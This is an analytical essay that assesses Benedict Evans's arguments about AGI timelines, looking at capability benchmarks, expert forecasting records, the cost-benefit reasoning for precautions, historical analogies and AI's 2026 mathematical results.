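
The test from Hendrycks and colleagues sets a threshold by placing a well-educated adult at 100 points. GPT-4 scored 27 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 57 in August 2025, a gain of about 12.5 points a year. At that rate, a model would reach 100 in early 2029. These scores make it possible to draw the chart that Evans said nobody could draw, with ChatGPT's models and people on one scale and a line between them. However, the projection is a poor forecast because it rests on two points. Both models also scored zero for storing new memories, so the same method applied to that ability alone gives no date.

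Evans's claim is therefore too strong as he states it. Researchers can plot people and models on the same chart, and a forecaster who names a threshold, such as completing software projects that take a person a month, can estimate when models will reach it, with a margin of error. But a date for AGI requires someone to decide which threshold counts as AGI.

### Averaging the experts

Without a measurement of how close AGI is, people turn to expert opinion. Evans objects to averaging experts' views. He compares it to surveying theologians, which would not settle the nature of God, and to bundling sub-prime mortgages into AAA bonds.

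The mortgage comparison is the better one, because it shows when averaging fails. Suppose each expert's estimate is typically wrong by an amount σ, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of n estimates is then typically wrong by

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero, and averaging 1,000 experts cuts the error to about a thirtieth of σ. If ρ is 0.3, the error never falls below 55 per cent of σ, however many experts are averaged. Correlation also explains why the bonds failed, since their ratings underestimated how many borrowers would default together. AI researchers read the same papers and see the same demonstrations, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

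Their answers also depend on the wording of the question. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, they gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain if the researchers had a settled view of AI.

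Individual views can also change quickly. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Wiblin recounts that two months later Karpathy tried new coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He may have been right to change his mind, since the agents had improved, but his earlier timetable seems to have come from the kind of instinct Evans describes.

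The latest large survey, from December 2024, covered more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium problems.

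Benjamin Todd scored this and other forecasts against 18 months of progress. Almost everybody had expected AI to move more slowly than it did. The largest underestimates came from the general public and from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting world events. AI experts came closer, but they also expected too little. Some of the forecasts were Todd's own:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
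|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 per cent time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

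This record is a partial answer to Evans's objection. Unlike a theologian's estimate, these forecasts can be checked within a year or two, and forecasters can learn from the result. Todd says he often guessed halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it. By the end of 2025 he had stopped doing this, and his forecasts improved. Someone who had simply extended the recent trend would have beaten most of the experts.

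The record also supports Evans's warning that experts "can all be wrong at the same time", although nearly all of them expected too little this time, whereas the researchers in his historical examples expected too much. Such shared errors make a survey of experts poor evidence either that AGI is near or that it is decades away.

Todd's scores also have limits. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the result supports a view he already held. The scores cover one short period when progress happened to be fast, and none of the forecasts in the table is about AGI itself. Most forecasters were also right to expect no large effects on employment or GDP by now, so they underestimated how well models would score more than they underestimated the economic effects.

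### What the laboratories claim

The leaders of AI companies were the main exception in Todd's review. They were only slightly too optimistic: what they expected within six months tended to take between six and eighteen. This record weakens the case for dismissing their forecasts as marketing. Evans often looks for the motive behind what the companies say, as in his 2024 remark about companies that encourage fear of AI to keep competitors out. The motive is real, but we can't tell from it whether the forecasts are wrong.

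Evans has stayed neutral on whether the models will keep improving. In his 2024 presentation, *AI Eats the World*, he left open whether scaling would continue. A year later he said that with PCs, the web and smartphones, people knew the physical limits of what could happen within the next year, whereas with LLMs ["we don't know how much better this could get"]. He also cited two Google leaders who disagreed about AGI. Sergey Brin, the company's co-founder, said the race to AGI was afoot, while Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, said AGI needed multiple further breakthroughs.

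Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more certain, writing in January 2025 that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI". The same month, Evans wrote in *Are better models better?* that no theoretical framework could show whether models would keep scaling or reach AGI. Both could be right, because a company can have a working method before anybody has a theory of it, as the F-1's engineers did. But Altman offered no test of his claim, and seven months later he named continuous learning as something AGI still required. That is hard to reconcile with already knowing how to build it, unless he meant only that he knew what to try next.

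Evans asked ChatGPT how many elevator operators the United States had in 1980. The census figure is 21,982, but ChatGPT gave wrong answers even when he supplied the document and told it where to look. He concluded that, as far as anyone knew, such errors were a fundamental property of the technology that a bit more engineering would not fix. He allowed that models might eventually be right 99.99 per cent of the time.

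Something like that seems to have happened in coding. Wiblin says coding agents suddenly became useful in late 2025 because more data and computing power had lowered their chance of error at each step of a long task. They were useful even though they still made some errors. Evans's example remains a fair warning about work where a user cannot spot a mistake without redoing the job.

Evans was less careful in his newsletter *15 February 2026* (Evans, 2026), which discussed a developer's viral blog post claiming that everything had changed since the previous autumn. He recommended the post to readers "not to agree, but to see the psychology". He may well have been right that investors were panicking, but METR's results support the developer's narrower point that coding models had improved sharply.

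In *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026), Evans argues that about half a dozen organisations have frontier models with roughly equal abilities, and that these overtake one another every few weeks. He knows of no mechanism that would give one organisation a lead the others could never match. Windows had such a mechanism, because developers wrote for the system with the most users and users bought the system with the most programs. He sees OpenAI's talk of $1.4 trillion in computing commitments as Altman's attempt to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and win the company a place among the giants.

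This is a strong commercial argument, but it concerns the gap between rival models, not how capable they are. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, released within weeks of each other in late 2025, had time horizons of about 4.9 and 5.9 hours, too close for METR's data to show which was higher. Both were roughly six or seven times the 50 minutes METR first reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though METR had changed some of the tasks in between. Rival models were similarly capable and improving quickly. If the companies remain this close, several may reach AGI at about the same time, and none may make much money from it.

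The commercial argument depends on what models become capable of. Evans names continuous learning as the most obvious breakthrough that could give one company a lasting lead, because a model that learned from its users would improve as more people used it. He sets the possibility aside because nobody can plan for it.

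## Evans's default expectation and his answer to unknown risk

In the last part of his essay, Evans asks whether people should "worry, or shrug" if nobody can say how close AGI is. He treats the danger as real but unknown. He thinks comparisons with fission or meteorites don't settle the question, partly because software brings benefits and a giant meteorite brings none. He also thinks worrying wouldn't achieve much, because nobody can stop the technology. He expects by default that LLMs will become more software and more automation and that "life will go on", which he calls "the answer I prefer myself".

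He expects automation with LLMs to cause more of the kinds of harm that earlier technology caused without AGI. He mentions the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and the British Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices after faulty accounting software showed money missing from their branches.

### Worry or shrug

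Not knowing how likely a disaster is doesn't justify calm any more than it justifies alarm. Someone who shrugs at the risk is acting as if it were small, and they have no grounds for assuming that.

It is still possible to decide sensibly without knowing the probability. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion, and a precaution costing $20 billion would halve the chance of it. If p is the probability of the disaster without the precaution, the precaution is worth buying when

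½ × p × $10 trillion > $20 billion

This holds for any p above 0.4 per cent. A government only has to judge that p is above that threshold and doesn't need to know whether it is 1 per cent or 20 per cent, because the precaution is worth taking either way.

Evans alludes to the standard objection when he mentions Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that people should live as believers because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite sacrifice. The objection is that this kind of reasoning justifies too much. If we replace the $10 trillion with the value of every future human life, the break-even probability falls almost to zero, and any frightening story can justify any expense. Such stories also cancel each other out, because someone could just as easily imagine the opposite danger. Pascal ignored the possibility of a god who punishes belief,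 and slowing AI down could be imagined to prevent a discovery that would have saved humanity.

The objection defeats arguments that rely on an enormous stake to make up for a tiny probability, but it has little force against the example above, where the stake is finite and the probability need only exceed 1 in 250. Carlsmith put the probability of an existential catastrophe at about 5 per cent. That was a personal judgement, but Evans gives no estimate of his own and no reason to think the risk is below 1 in 250.

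The halving is the least certain number in the example. If nobody knows what form the danger would take, nobody can be sure that a particular precaution would reduce it. This favours measures that would be useful in many futures. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes such a plan from the research organisation RAND in his newsletter (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*). RAND advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, because much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. It recommends monitoring the most advanced systems at home and abroad, developing technology to verify international agreements, and preparing emergency plans. A government could do all of this without deciding whether AGI is near.

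### Meteorites and fission

Evans rejects the comparison with meteorites because we know that they are real, that they could destroy humanity and that they do us no good. He adds, "And yet, we're not really looking for them."

Evans was wrong about the largest asteroids. In 1998 NASA set out to find at least 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids a kilometre or more across, which are big enough to cause a global catastrophe, and by 2011 it had done so. In 2022, to test whether people could deflect an asteroid, it crashed a spacecraft into a small one, Dimorphos, and changed its orbit. Evans is closer to right about medium-sized asteroids. Congress told NASA in 2005 to find 90 per cent of those at least 140 metres across by 2020, and NASA had found fewer than half of them when he wrote.

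An asteroid a kilometre wide hits the Earth perhaps once in 500,000 years, so the chance in any century is about 1 in 5,000. Governments still paid to search for these asteroids, and the search replaced much of the uncertainty with a list of objects that are not going to hit us. Nobody can predict the course of AGI the way we can calculate an asteroid's orbit, but testing new models for dangerous abilities is a similar response to an unknown risk.

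Looking for asteroids costs only money, but slowing AI down would also delay whatever good it does. If the $20 billion precaution also delayed $180 billion of benefits, the break-even probability would rise from 0.4 to 4 per cent. The benefits therefore make precautions harder to justify without making the disaster less likely.

Evans also observes that automation has mostly been very good for people over the last 200 years. People who lost work to machines could usually move to work that machines couldn't do. AGI could do much of that new work too, so the historical record is a good guide to software that falls short of AGI but a much weaker guide to AGI.

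Evans objects that people who use the fission analogy already know what fission does. But he also quotes a passage that P. G. Wodehouse published in 1934, when nobody knew. The narrator, Bertie Wooster, has read that the people trying to split the atom have no idea what will happen if they succeed. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Within weeks another physicist, Leo Szilard, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard later assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

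Neither man could have known who was right, because physicists didn't discover fission until the end of 1938. The early 1930s are therefore a closer analogy for AGI than the bomb is, and the expert who shrugged then was wrong. One example doesn't show that shrugging is usually a mistake, but Szilard's precaution took little effort, and he took it before anyone could tell him how large the risk was.

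### "You can't ban mathematics"

Evans next supposes the "doomers" are right, and asks what anyone could do about it. The methods are public and open-source models are spreading. LLMs needed many expensive chips in 2024, but he expected that within a decade models would be more efficient and the chips would be everywhere. He compares trying to stop AI with trying to stop people from building nuclear bombs in their garages out of household materials.

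Evans was right about efficiency. In his May 2026 presentation, he says the efficiency of running models improves by a factor of 50 to 100 each year. Anyone can download open-weight models, and the best of them are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government that tried to keep today's AI abilities from the public permanently would probably fail.

The most advanced models require projects so large that companies can't easily hide them, which gives governments something to regulate besides mathematics. Evans noted in 2024 that Nvidia had sold $47.5 billion of chips in 12 months. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, report that its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in a single quarter of 2026. Much of the spending comes from a few companies. According to Evans's slides, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta planned about $700 billion of capital spending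 for the year, and Nvidia couldn't get its manufacturer to add capacity fast enough. Data centres also need a lot of electricity. In November 2025 Evans estimated that AI might add one percentage point to the roughly 2 per cent annual growth in American power demand, and that the extra generating capacity would be hard to build quickly.

The basic physics of nuclear weapons has been public for decades, yet only nine countries have them, largely because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make. Evans's garage example assumes no such obstacle. The need for chips is still a similar obstacle for frontier AI, though it may not last.

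Slowing AI down is also different from banning it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *AI #197* as a five-part vision for legislation. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he wants outside testing of frontier models and government power to block risky training. He would also have companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

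Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One company can evidently slow down, but doing so alone achieves little, which is a reason for legislation if the delay is worth having. Evans suspects the motives of companies that warn of AI's dangers, and his suspicion could extend to Anthropic, although the company bears the burden of its own delay. Its shares had begun trading less than two weeks before the announcement.

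Even if Evans is right that nobody can stop AI for good, AI could still be a large danger rather than "just" more software. If AGI will arrive anyway "on a scale of decades", as he writes, there is more reason to prepare for it, and a delay of a few years would give people time to do so.

### As big as the internet, and no bigger

Evans has since turned his default into a more definite forecast. In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Knowledge Project, he called AI "only the biggest thing since the iPhone". His base case was another platform shift, his term for a change that reorganises the technology industry, as PCs, the web and smartphones did. In ten years, he said, AI would "just be software". Companies would build everything new around it for 10 or 15 years, until something else came along, and its effects on jobs and productivity would be like those of earlier shifts.

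By May 2026, Evans was telling Lenny's Podcast that AI was as big a deal as the internet or mobile, but no bigger. According to Podcast Digest's *The most rational take on AI you'll hear this year* (2026), he also said that AI would change the world over the next ten years even if the models stopped improving the next day.

In the slides he published that month, Evans explains how he expects this to happen. Sometimes a job consists of one task and automation eliminates it, as happened to American elevator attendants after Otis launched an automatic elevator in 1950. More often the job changes or new work appears. Barcodes made stock-keeping cheaper, so supermarkets stocked about five times as many products. Evans doesn't know which pattern will apply to the Philippines' outsourcing industry, which employs 2 million people and accounts for 8 per cent of the country's GDP.

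The term AGI doesn't appear in the text of those slides or in the summaries of ten recent essays listed on his website in November 2026, which deal with adoption, jobs, prices and OpenAI's strategy. The same month, he gave a new presentation, *AI Questions*, at the Slush conference in Helsinki. His interest has largely moved from whether machines will match people to who will make money from current AI.

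In the May presentation he suggests that every question about AI has one of two answers: "No-one knows" or "What happened the last time that everything changed?" He also tells his audience to presume radical uncertainty. This uncertainty fits badly with the claim that AI will be *only* as big as the internet, because someone who doesn't know how much the models will improve can't rule out a larger effect. In late 2025 he considered a wider range of outcomes than his base case. Dubach, in *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, summarises that range as running from "just more software" to a single intelligence that handles everything.

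Past technology shifts don't establish the missing limit either. Evans lists four: mainframes, PCs, the web and smartphones. Under a rough rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, a pattern that has held in n cases without exception has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of holding in the next. With four cases, that is five in six, which leaves about a 17 per cent chance that generative AI breaks the pattern. The rule assumes that we know nothing else about AI, so this is hardly a forecast, but four cases can't justify much more confidence that the pattern will hold.

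### Shallow use

The best evidence for Evans's expectation is how little most people use AI. In May 2026 he reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, but only about 5 per cent paid, and at least 80 per cent had sent fewer than 1,000 prompts in 2025. He concluded that consumer use was "a mile wide and an inch deep". In *How will OpenAI compete?*, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, he argues that if people use a product only once or twice a week, and have no use for it on most days, "it hasn't changed their life".

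The figure for prompts is weaker than it looks. Evans took it from totals that users shared after OpenAI sent them a summary of their year, and those users may not be typical. A thousand prompts a year is 2.7 a day, so someone could use ChatGPT every day and still fall below that number. Counting prompts also makes less sense now that one prompt can set an agent working for hours. The same slides show revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic growing explosively, with coding among the uses that already work.

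Still, the figures support Evans's view that people take a long time to work out what a new technology is for. They are weak evidence about AGI, because they measure how people use the models rather than what the models can do. Most people might still use ChatGPT only occasionally even if AGI were two years away.

A technology also doesn't need many users to have large effects. Mowshowitz reports that in early December 2026 American security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. The government and eight companies, including Google and Microsoft, urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. He concludes that AI will gain abilities nobody thought to list in advance. A few people with such an ability could force everyone else to replace their security software, including people who don't use AI.

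### The 2026 proofs

The strongest evidence against Evans comes from mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, in November 2026. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), though the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit.

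These results make it harder to expect LLMs to stall on hard problems as earlier waves of AI did, because LLMs have now solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics. They don't contradict the 2024 essay, which left open whether LLMs would get to AGI. Clark (2026, *Import AI 477*) said in an October lecture to the International Monetary Fund that everyone should take AI progress seriously. He thinks we are in the early stages of the singularity, meaning runaway technological change. He has a stake in the claim, but he made it before the Riemann proof.

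Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check a proof and models can practise against the checker. The most important question is whether AI research is similar. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If it is roughly right, AI is already helping to build its successors, though engineers have also long used computers to design the chips for newer ones.

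Two responses from November 2026 show how far informed people still disagree. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think slow adaptation by people and organisations will set the pace, and they see a growing gap between AI's results on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of the progress in mathematics.

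METR's tests support Kapoor and his co-authors on one point, since models that do well on checkable tasks still couldn't design a useful evaluation. But part of AI research is checkable, because a new training method either lowers the error or doesn't, and Patel's argument requires only that this part speed up the rest. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are close to Evans on how quickly society will change, but they respond to AI's risks with more than a shrug. They want institutions reformed and call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

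### What would refute "just more software"

Any AGI would fit the description "just more software", so the claim can be refuted only if it is read as a forecast that rules out some outcomes. Evans made it testable on The Knowledge Project when he said AI would affect employment and productivity much as earlier platform shifts had.

American labour productivity grew by roughly 3 per cent a year during the internet boom of 1995 to 2004. If AI raised that growth to 6 per cent a year for several years, the comparison with the internet would fail. About four in five Americans aged 25 to 54 had jobs both before and after smartphones arrived. A lasting fall well below that share, without a recession to explain it, would also count against Evans. The clearest evidence against him would be machines taking new kinds of work from the start, because his argument about jobs depends on people moving into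 that work.

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people who expect superintelligence tend to make together: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Evans's forecast about jobs and productivity directly contradicts only the third. Someone could accept the first two and still agree with him for a while, if factories, hospitals and governments were slow to use the new systems. But a system far more capable than any person would already be more than Evans means by "just" software, even before it affected the economic figures.

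Waiting for those figures to change is risky, because the best time to take precautions may have passed by then. Tests of messy, practical work could give an earlier warning. Wiblin describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and a shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He considers the gap between clean and messy tasks one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. If AI managers came to run such businesses as well as people do, Kapoor, his co-authors and Evans would all lose much of their reason for expecting slow change.

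Some forecasters have also made predictions for 2027. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at more than 50 per cent. Ege Erdil puts that chance at around 20 per cent. For 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Superintelligence would refute Evans, but laundry-folding robots would fit the automation he expects.
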